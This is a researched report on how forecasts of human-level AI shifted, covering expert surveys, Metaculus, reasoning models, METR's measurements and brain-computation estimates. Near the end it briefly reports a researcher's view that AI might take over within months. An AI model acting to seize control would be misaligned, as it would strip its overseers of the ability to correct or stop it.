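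The survey had only 91 respondents, all self-selected. It may also understate deference. A reader of the results pointed out that people like to think they have their own view, and Clarke suspected that some of the less popular names on the list deferred to the more popular ones. Clarke also thought it would be easier than expected to shift the community's beliefs just by talking to lots of people.

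Some forecasters have tried to limit the problem. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests that people without time to form their own view should name the person they rely on instead of just saying "median 2040". In *Broad timelines*, one forecaster says their published probabilities are closer to their independent view than to the view they hold after considering other people's, "to avoid deference cascades", in which people mistake each other's borrowed numbers for independent ones.

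There is no comparable evidence for the researchers who answered the ESPAI. Most hadn't thought much about when HLMI would arrive, which suggests that they weren't following the forums, but also that they might have repeated a number they had seen elsewhere. The invitation emails linked to earlier ESPAI surveys, for example. But anyone who copied the 2022 result would have answered 2059 or 2060, so this kind of copying would have reduced the shift toward earlier dates.

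### Did Open Philanthropy keep timelines long?

The sharpest argument about copying began in December 2025, when Yudkowsky (2025) charged in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy's view of timelines had been badly wrong, that funding had depended on that view, and that it had crowded out better ones. He wrote that as late as 2020 the organization's position seemed to center on Cotra's report, which put the median about 30 years away. He recalled staff telling him that views like this would decide whether his own institute got money. He asked people with inside knowledge to prove him wrong about the period before ChatGPT.

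Several commenters tried to rebut the LessWrong version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. One, a researcher who had worked at a center with Open Philanthropy funding, accepted that a median of about 30 years fairly summarized the organization's view around 2020. The researcher also agreed that some communities had shown "a lot of deference" to Open Philanthropy, but attributed this to its reputation for good thinking rather than to its money. Its staff had apparently worried about influencing grantees, and one had frustrated the researcher by refusing to give an opinion on a question for that reason.

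Another participant denied that the 30-year figure had guided the grants, and said that most of the money for AI safety was aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines because staff thought they could do more good there. Karnofsky had already written in 2016 that he saw a more than 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and that this was an important reason for giving the cause so much priority. Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and compared such statements to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship conceding a 10% chance that it will sink within the week.

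Others disputed that the people around Open Philanthropy shared one view. The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading figure in effective altruism, thought they had generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did. He admitted his own view had been wrong. Toby Ord, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave figures from a 2017 exercise there in which eight staff members independently drew probability curves for the arrival of AGI. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

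Ord's figures are the best evidence in the dispute, because they were recorded at the time and everyone else was relying on memory. They show that a year after ESPAI respondents had collectively said 2061, a group of eight people who thought about the subject full time already had a median date of 2034. The eight opinions are not clearly independent, though, since four colleagues gave dates within a year of each other, and people who work in the same building can agree without seeing each other's answers.

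If such people already expected AGI in the 2030s, part of the apparent shift since then is a change in whose forecasts get attention. Some of them may have kept quiet. One participant remembered a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. The two feared that speaking openly would draw others into building AI before those others understood the danger. If people like this later shared their views publicly, long-held opinions would look new.

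The economic researcher Matthew Barnett pointed out that forecasts can also differ because they predict different events. Cotra's 2050 date was for transformative AI, which her report defined as software able to speed up economic growth tenfold, to 20 or 30% a year. Barnett still found a median of around 2050 reasonable for that event, and his own was 2045. Some of the gap between Cotra's date and a forecast of AGI by 2030 would therefore remain even if everyone agreed about the technology.

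The replies rebut about half of Yudkowsky's charge. Open Philanthropy had a recognizable view, and Clarke's survey shows that people in the community deferred to its author. But there is little evidence that the organization imposed the view through its grants, and some evidence that it spent money based on the opposite assumption. Deference was never complete, even at the top. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky called the report the biggest "non-trust-based input" into his thinking, which implies that he also relied on the judgment of people he trusted.

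Deference like this can magnify a change in opinion as well as delay one. In 2022, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040, and readers who relied on her could have moved theirs by ten years without examining any new evidence. A poll of the community would have recorded these as separate changes of mind, even though the readers had only followed Cotra.

### What is left of the shift

Between the summer of 2022 and the fall of 2023, AI researchers very likely did change their minds, moving their forecasts about a decade earlier. The shift appears in both the HLMI and the FAOL answers, and it is too large to be explained by the added venues or by where respondents had studied. Researchers could have copied the earlier dates from others, but whoever first chose those dates must have had some reason. The evidence would be stronger if AI Impacts had recontacted its 2022 respondents, as Zhang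 and colleagues did with those from 2016.

There was almost no shift before 2022. By 2019 the matched researchers' forecasts had moved later, if they had moved at all, and the ESPAI date stayed within a year of 2060. The longer series compare different groups' forecasts of different events, though they seem to show a steady move toward earlier dates, from 2085 in 2005 or from LessWrong's 2080 in 2011 to the 2030s today.

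The evidence after 2023 is thinner. According to Grace and colleagues, Metaculus users moved their median for the first general AI system from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, but different users may have answered the same question in those two years. LEAP's matched panelists moved slightly in the same direction.

The evidence that experts changed their minds is much stronger than the evidence for the dates they gave. A researcher who answered "40 years" and later "25 years" to the same survey question almost certainly came to expect faster progress in AI, even if different wording would have led to answers of 80 and 50 years.

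## Which evidence changed forecasters' minds?

One way to find out what made forecasters choose earlier dates is to compare when their forecasts changed with when new AI systems came out. If a forecast changed just after a system's release, that system is a likely cause. Timing can rule out results that nobody knew about when the forecast changed, but it can rarely identify a single cause, because AI companies often release several systems within weeks of each other.

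Another way to tell which evidence changed forecasters' minds is to look at the reasons they gave. These can help distinguish the effects of two developments that happened at the same time, but people don't always know what persuaded them and may come up with a respectable reason afterward. Stated reasons are most convincing when a forecaster said beforehand what would change their mind.

### Six years of one question

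The best record of when forecasters changed their minds is the Metaculus question about the first general AI system. To qualify, a single system must meet four conditions. It must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try hard to expose it and can send it text, images and audio. With a suitable robot body, it must assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. It must average 90% on a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each. It must also solve 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems at the first attempt.

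80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict, because a system that could do most office work would fail if it couldn't control a robot. It also considers the definition too loose, because a system that passed might still be unable to carry out a long project or have a new scientific idea.

In 2020 Metaculus users thought AGI was about 50 years away. Within four years, according to 80,000 Hours, their mean estimate had fallen to five years. Since four years had passed, the predicted date had moved about 41 years earlier. The median at the start of 2025 was a little later than the mean.

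| When | Median date for AGI | Some of the news since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | |
| 2023 | 2039 | The models of spring 2022, ChatGPT |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | Reasoning models |
| Early 2026 | November 2033 | METR's task lengths, GPT-5 |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | Much better coding agents |
| Early December 2026 | April 2030 | METR's report on Anthropic |

In mid-2026 the Metaculus forecast was still very uncertain, with the middle half of the probability falling between March 2028 and October 2036.

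The forecast date moved roughly a decade earlier in the spring of 2022 alone. Between March and May, DeepMind's Chinchilla showed that developers had been training language models on too little text. Google's PaLM, a very large language model, could explain jokes and work through arithmetic problems in words. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 drew pictures from written descriptions, and DeepMind's Gato used a single network to chat, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato perhaps best fit a question about one system with many abilities, but the timing doesn't show which of the four mattered most.

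Metaculus has a separate question about a weaker kind of AGI, which doesn't require a robot. Among other things, a single system must solve the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The Decoder reported that the forecast had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. No such system had arrived by January 2026, and by mid-2026 the forecast was September 2027. The forecasters were reasonable to move the date earlier, but they probably moved it a little too far.

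### Famous results that hardly moved the surveys

Some of the best-known advances in AI had little visible effect on researchers' forecasts in surveys. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network built at the University of Toronto, won a contest in recognizing objects in photographs by a wide margin, which led much of the field to switch to neural networks. Yet Müller and Bostrom's poll, which ran from 2012 to 2013, gave dates between 2040 and 2050, and the 2016 ESPAI gave 2061. The two surveys used different definitions, so this doesn't prove that AlexNet had no effect, but there is no sign that it brought the expected date of human-level AI closer.

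In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. The 2016 ESPAI began about two months later, and its respondents' combined forecast for human-level AI was 2061, 45 years away. No earlier survey had asked the same question, so AlphaGo's effect on their answers is unknown.

The results of 2020 are a better test because ESPAI surveys took place before and after them. In January, OpenAI researchers published "scaling laws", which showed that a language model's errors fall in a regular way as developers increase its size, training data and training computation. That spring, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a model large enough to pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its instructions. Unlike the victory at Go, these results gave forecasters a trend to extend. Even so, the date in the 2022 ESPAI was 2060, only one year earlier than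 in 2016.

The 2022 survey took place in the summer, after Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL·E 2 and Gato. Metaculus users had just moved their date by about a decade in response to those models, but the researchers' date hardly changed. So the evidence alone can't explain when people change their minds. Metaculus users had chosen to follow the question and could revise their answers at any time, while most researchers hadn't thought much about it until they were emailed a survey.

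Some researchers may not have tried the latest tools. According to 80,000 Hours, survey respondents in 2022 didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027, although programmers were already using AI to write some of their code.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and GPT-4, a much stronger model, followed in March 2023. By that fall the ESPAI date had moved to 2047. Both releases fell between the two surveys, so we can't use timing to separate their effects. GPT-4 was a large technical advance, while ChatGPT was a smaller one that OpenAI had made by training an existing kind of model to hold a conversation. But ChatGPT was free and easy to use, so a computer vision researcher who had never read a paper on language models could now ask it about computer vision. 80,000 Hours concludes that the experts were as surprised as everyone else.

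### Researchers who explained themselves

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, changed his mind after ChatGPT. In 2023 he told a US Senate hearing that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might come within a few years or a few decades. He said he changed his estimate because recent progress had been unexpectedly fast, particularly in systems that handle language. Geoffrey Hinton also revised his estimate around the same time.

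Bengio's account fits the surveys well. He knew the research behind language models as well as almost anyone, and the papers on GPT-3 and scaling had been public for more than two years. Apparently he didn't realize how much those papers mattered for his own forecast until he saw working systems.

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an excellent record, also came to expect AGI sooner. In 2023 they gave it about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030, considerably earlier than their 2022 forecast, according to 80,000 Hours. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the change, but it can't explain why Samotsvety expected AGI so much sooner than other superforecasters. In a 2022 survey, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI only by about 2048, nearly twenty years later than Samotsvety's date for the same probability. Samotsvety's members had studied AI much more closely, though a selection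 effect may also have contributed to the difference.

### Why dates became earlier in early 2025

OpenAI announced the first reasoning models, o1 and o3, in late 2024. Developers train such a model by having it attempt many mathematics or programming problems and rewarding correct answers. The model also reasons at length in writing before it answers. In a podcast essay from January 2026, 80,000 Hours recalls that the new models could suddenly do many things that earlier ones had failed at badly. Within weeks, the heads of the leading companies were talking about AGI arriving in two to five years.

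In March 2025 METR published a way to measure such progress over time. METR timed human experts on software tasks, then found how long the tasks were that an AI could complete half of the time. This length, called the time horizon, had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Forecasters could extend the trend to estimate when AI would complete tasks that take experts a week or a month.

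The following month, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described in detail how AI might automate its own development during 2027 and soon become far more capable than people. The story reached a huge audience. 2027 was the authors' single most likely year, but many readers took it to be their median. The most likely year comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published at the time, gave Kokotajlo's median for such an "intelligence explosion" as 2028, a year later than when work on the project began the previous summer. The best-known advocate of short timelines had therefore moved his date later while much of the AI world was moving toward earlier ones.

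### Faster progress, later dates

In the second half of 2025, many forecasters who had moved toward earlier dates shifted back toward later ones. Over the year, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, moved his median forecast for the full automation of AI research from about January 2032 to about January 2034. He also moved the date by which he saw a 25% chance of it from about July 2028 to July 2030.

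Greenblatt's case is useful because he had described beforehand what very fast progress might look like. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls that, in that scenario, AI might have been completing eight-hour tasks by August. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. Developers had greatly increased the computation they spent on training, but Greenblatt saw no very large jumps in ability as a result.

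Yet progress had sped up. METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer term. Greenblatt still moved his dates later because he had thought progress might be even faster. An observer looking only at the release dates would have wrongly guessed that progress had stalled.

One of the other reasons 80,000 Hours gives for the change is that models trained to reason about mathematics and code mostly didn't become good at messier work, such as organizing an event. Many people had hoped they would. A senior employee at an AI company said the lack of transfer had lengthened his timeline because it removed one route to unexpectedly fast progress.

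More than two thirds of the improvement in reasoning models also seemed to come from giving them longer to think. A company can raise the time a model spends on a question from nothing to a minute, but there aren't enough computer chips to raise it from one minute to a hundred for all users. Part of the progress of 2024 and 2025 may therefore have been a one-time gain.

The philosopher Toby Ord, who made the most detailed public estimates, also argued that the new training method was very inefficient. A model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn from them only whether its final answer was right. Ord estimated that a model might learn a millionth as much from each unit of computation as it does in the earlier stage of training, when it learns to predict text.

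The AI Futures Project moved its forecast later for a different reason. It had mainly corrected its own reasoning, rather than responding to a new AI system. Its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. According to 80,000 Hours, the old model had not accounted for how improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

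### And back again in 2026

80,000 Hours recorded its explanation of the long timelines on January 29, 2026, and added an update in February because experts were moving toward earlier dates again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had come out on the same day, and both were much better than earlier models at doing long programming tasks on their own. Programmers were reporting that AI had transformed their work.

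The update also reported objections to two of the arguments for later dates. The research group Epoch AI pointed out that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of about five to ten each year, so thinking time that is too expensive now may soon be affordable. It also noted that Ord's estimate of a millionth rested on little data, mostly from the first reasoning models. Other researchers objected that Ord's measure missed the main benefit of the new training, which lets models do tasks that older ones could never complete, however long they were given to think.

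In 2022, Ajeya Cotra moved her median for transformative AI ten years earlier. On January 14, 2026, she predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, up from about five hours at the time of her forecast. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours only weeks later. METR's tests contained few tasks that long, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra didn't take the exact number literally but still concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

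Cotra and Greenblatt used the same measure but revised their forecasts in opposite directions. Greenblatt had allowed for a faster rise than occurred, and Cotra had expected a slower one.

In April the AI Futures Project published four reasons for moving Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR had released a new version of its measurements, and the group had added results for recent models. Partly because of these changes, Kokotajlo now thought the time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Finally, Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he lowered his estimate of the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

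The last reason, Kokotajlo's impression of one model, is a judgment, and by a simple calculation it accounts for about a third of the revision. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or a little over six months at four months per doubling.

The group was also becoming less happy with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August they therefore added a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the excess over normal speed is 0.5. The method assumes this excess doubles at regular intervals, so the speedup goes from 1.5 to 2, then 3, then 5. The new methods made the group's dates only slightly earlier.

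### The report on Anthropic

The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR looked at internal data on models, computation and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

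Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speedup by November at less than 4%. Kokotajlo had previously estimated a 50% chance that, before 2029, there would be a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. All the forecasters in the group now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

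They checked this date with several simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, and extending employees' own reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. The two methods use different data, so the result depends less on METR's estimate. However, employees may overstate how much AI helps them, and the group hadn't worked out why its earlier model had been wrong.

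The report also changed other forecasters' minds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives two reasons for a shorter timeline: AI was already speeding up research more than he had realized, and its contribution was growing faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Patel had earlier stressed that AI models were becoming impressive much faster than they were becoming useful. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thought AI might take over within six to twelve months.

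Outsiders cannot easily examine the evidence behind all these revisions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. If the true figure is 1.4 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is a speedup of about 1.3 instead of 1.7. That would be much closer to what the AI Futures Project's model predicted.

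Forecasters who revised their forecasts because of the report were therefore partly deferring to METR's judgment. This may be sensible, since METR's staff saw material that nobody else outside Anthropic had seen. But if they misread that material, many of the revised forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

### A skeptic who stayed put

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's main AI laboratory, published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018. He expected that in 2048 there would be a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog, and that no robot before 2050 would understand people the way a six-year-old does. He has reviewed the list every year and kept his dates, even after the release of ChatGPT and the reasoning models.

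Brooks argues that when people see a machine perform a task well, they assume it has the general competence a person would need to do the same. Someone who can write a good legal essay can usually also advise a client, but a machine that writes one may not be able to. He also thinks that forecasters extend exponential trends too far, and that new technology takes much longer to spread than its inventors expect.

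These arguments explain why ChatGPT didn't change his mind. He expects people to overrate a language model's good performance. A weakness of this position is that it can be used to discount almost any new result, though his own predictions are at least specific enough to be proven wrong. His predictions are also about robots, which have advanced more slowly than chatbots.

Other skeptics now expect human-level AI sooner, though they still hold their original objections. Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun have long argued that language models lack something essential to intelligence. 80,000 Hours cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that both once thought human-level AI was decades away and now expect it in about ten years.

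### Evidence or mood?

The swings in opinion during 2025 and 2026 look like changes of mood. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of AI ability, and 80,000 Hours notes that the best score had been rising twice as fast since April 2024 as before. GPT-5 was right on this faster trend. There was therefore no slowdown to explain the pessimism of late 2025. 80,000 Hours thinks opinion probably overshot in both directions, but says it has little confidence in its own technical explanation.

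But forecasts changed less than the discussion around them suggested. Greenblatt complained that people thought his timeline had changed a lot when it had changed only moderately. The Metaculus median moved 28 months later between the start of 2025 and early 2026, partly because 2025 passed without AGI arriving. In January 2025, users gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, or very roughly 10% for each year. Ruling out 2025 would therefore have moved the median to the date by which the old forecast gave AGI a 55% chance of arriving. That date would be about a year after the old median, because the forecast probability rises by about four to six percentage points a year near the median. That leaves about 16 months of the shift for bad news to explain.

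There is also a statistical test for whether a forecast moves too much. If a forecaster starts with probability *p* and changes it only in response to new information, the squares of all the changes, up to the day the answer is known, should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average. A forecaster who swings with the prevailing mood will produce a larger total.

The Metaculus medians and ranges imply roughly these probabilities of AGI by the end of 2030: 47% at the start of 2025, 33% in early 2026, 51% in mid-2026 and 53% in December 2026. The squares of the three changes (−0.14, +0.18 and +0.02) add up to about 0.05. The expected total for the whole period to the end of 2030 is 0.47 × 0.53, or about 0.25, so about a fifth of the expected movement had occurred in about a third of the time. Four readings will miss any swings in between, but on this evidence the reversals were not too large to be responses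 to news.

These revisions may not all have been justified. Mowshowitz thought that many people who changed their forecasts in November 2026 should have done so earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. He also worried that some were now going too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

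The Metaculus date supports the idea that much of the change came before METR's report. It moved three years between early and mid-2026, when coding agents were improving quickly, and only another seven months by early December, after the report.

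## How did forecasters turn a neuron count into a date?

Long before anyone could measure the length of tasks AI can handle, some forecasters based their dates on the human brain. The brain is the only known system with human-level intelligence, so its size gives a rough idea of how much computation human-level AI might need. An estimate made this way is called a brain anchor. If computing gets cheaper at a steady rate, a forecaster can work out when that much computation will be affordable.

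Comparisons with neurons and synapses contributed to some bad forecasts, but they also helped produce two early dates that now look plausible, Ray Kurzweil's 2029 and Shane Legg's 2028.

### The calculation

A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses to other cells through connections called synapses. The usual calculation multiplies four numbers:

operations per second = neurons × connections per neuron × signals per second × operations per signal

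The human brain has about 10¹¹ (100 billion) neurons, each with roughly 10³ to 10⁴ connections. Forecasters have mostly assumed that each connection carries between 1 and 100 signals a second. They also had to estimate how many arithmetic operations a computer needs to reproduce the effect of one signal. The simplest assumption is one, because a signal makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire, and a computer can represent that with a single addition.

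To get a date, the forecaster also needs the price of computing. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) mentions a chip that could do about 10¹⁴ operations a second and cost about $10,000. The table shows when $10,000 would buy enough computing to match a brain, assuming that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 18 months.

| Connections per neuron | Signals per second | Operations per second | Year |
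|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10¹⁴ | 2020 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10¹⁵ | 2025 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10¹⁶ | 2030 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10¹⁷ | 2035 |

The highest estimate is 1,000 times the lowest, but the dates are only 15 years apart. With a doubling every 1.5 years, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of *k* moves the date by 1.5 × log₂ *k* years. A tenfold error takes 3.3 doublings to make up, which is about five years, or 6.6 years if each doubling takes two. This makes the method attractive, because a forecaster can be badly wrong about the brain and still get a usable date, as long as computing keeps getting cheaper at the assumed rate.

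The assumed budget for the computer affects the date as much as the estimate of the brain's computing power does. Allowing $10 million instead of $10,000 makes the date 15 years earlier in every row.

### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started making such estimates in the early 1970s, when AI researchers' computers did about a million operations a second. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought these machines were already fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* how his estimates changed.

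| When | Computing needed (operations per second) | Kind of computer | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A special project costing a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's date moved about 45 years later, from the mid-1980s to 2030, mainly because he assumed a much smaller budget. He had stopped expecting anyone to pay for a project on the scale of the Apollo program. In 1974 he had found that the price of transistors was falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, cutting the budget from a few billion dollars to $1,000 adds more than thirty years, while raising the estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ adds ten.

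The later estimates use methods other than counting signals. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10⁶ × 10 × 100, or 10⁹, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

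The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the weak one. Moravec scaled by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Scaling by neuron count, using the paper's own figures of 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, would have given only 10¹² and a date about ten years earlier. Either way, he had to assume that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina. As a check, he pointed to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with about a thirtieth of the estimated power of a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that.

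Moravec predicted in his paper that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. He expected intelligence to take longer, writing in *Rise of the Robots* that robots with this much computing power would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

He also predicted that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when human labor was already plentiful and cheap, so AI research would have to wait for cheap machines. He was wrong. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on computers, which they can afford because a single trained model can serve millions of customers.

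### Bostrom's two bounds

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Nick Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits a second, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations a second, treating each bit as an operation. He took this as an upper bound on the brain's computing power and Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower bound.

The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 did 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Its speed would have to double about six times to reach the lower bound and sixteen times to reach the upper. Assuming each doubling took 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. He expected leading AI laboratories to have equally powerful machines within another ten years.

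Supercomputers reached the predicted speeds on schedule. Bostrom noted in an October 2005 postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. By 2020, Japan's Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, according to Carlsmith.

Bostrom was right about when the computers would arrive but wrong about the software. He expected researchers to develop it by working out the basic principles of how the brain learns, and offered "a wild guess" that they would know enough in about fifteen years, or by 2012, but they didn't. He also doubted backpropagation, a training method that adjusts each connection in a neural network according to how much it contributed to the network's error. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". Developers later used it to train GPT-4 and other large language models.

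In the abstract of "How Long Before Superintelligence?", Nick Bostrom promised a case for believing that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century. He was not forecasting that it would, and in 2008 he added that he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

### Kurzweil's safety margin

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave several estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. One was Moravec's retina calculation. Another was based on software that could locate sounds as well as people can. The software needed 10¹¹ calculations a second to do the work of at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so matching the whole brain would take about 10¹⁴. An estimate based on a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, was 10¹⁵. Kurzweil then used 10¹⁶ to be safe.

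Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations a second early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He expected the same power to cost $1,000 by around 2020, and the software to take about a decade longer. Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005) quotes him as saying that the controversy was now "focused on the algorithms". He predicted that a machine would be able to pass the Turing test in 2029, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He expected the singularity in 2045, around the time when $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for all living human brains combined.

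Kurzweil thought these dates were very robust to errors in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity. If he had underestimated it by a factor of 1,000, he wrote, the singularity would come only about eight years later, and a factor of a billion would delay it by about 21 years. With a constant doubling time of 18 months, the delays would be 15 and 45 years. His were shorter because he assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking.

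That assumption failed. At the 2020 price Carlsmith gives, $1,000 bought about 10¹³ operations a second, a thousandth of what Kurzweil had predicted. Consumer graphics cards offered better value but still fell short by a factor of about a hundred. His date of 2029 could still prove right, partly because AI companies were willing to pay far more than $1,000.

### Copying a particular brain

Whole brain emulation needs a more demanding calculation because the software must reproduce a particular person's brain, not just match its abilities with an efficient program. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for it through the Future of Humanity Institute. They estimated the computation needed at different levels of detail and the earliest year in which $1 million would buy it.

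| What the computer simulates | Operations per second | Earliest year, trend in ordinary computers | Earliest year, trend in supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| Individual neurons and their signals | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity inside neurons | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| The chemistry of metabolism | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

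Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that exact numbers weren't necessary, because a tenfold increase in complexity "only adds circa 5 years". Carlsmith noticed that their figure for individual neurons should apparently be 10¹⁹ by the method they used elsewhere in the table, but correcting it would move the date by only about four to six years. The choice of level of detail matters more, because it can change the requirement by many factors of ten, and nobody knew which level was necessary. In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, most participants seemed to place it somewhere between individual neurons and the chemistry of metabolism. The requirements for those two levels differ by a factor of ten million, which moves the date in the table by 25 years on one trend and 45 on the other.

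The computing power that $1 million bought in 2020 fell between the roadmap's two price trends. At $10,000 per chip, it was about 10¹⁶ operations a second. The supercomputer trend implied more than 10¹⁸, and the trend in ordinary computers implied less than 10¹⁵.

These dates are for hardware alone. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if simulating the electrical activity inside neurons is enough. Meeting that date also depends on scanning a brain finely enough to know what to simulate.

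### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts for his 2020 report and compared several methods. He found that many earlier estimates, including Bostrom's, had assumed far too high a firing rate. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but they can't sustain that rate because each signal uses energy. According to one study he cites, an average of 1.8 signals a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

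Carlsmith therefore assumed that each synapse carries 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second across the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Some scientists think that reproducing one signal takes dozens of operations, and a model must also account for learning. Allowing for such complications, he found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible. He thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do everything a brain does, and put the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

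Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough to match the brain's abilities, but a program that doesn't imitate the brain might need much less. He compares the problem to planning a bridge when there is already one across the river. Counting the bricks in the old bridge shows how many are sufficient, though a better design might use far fewer.

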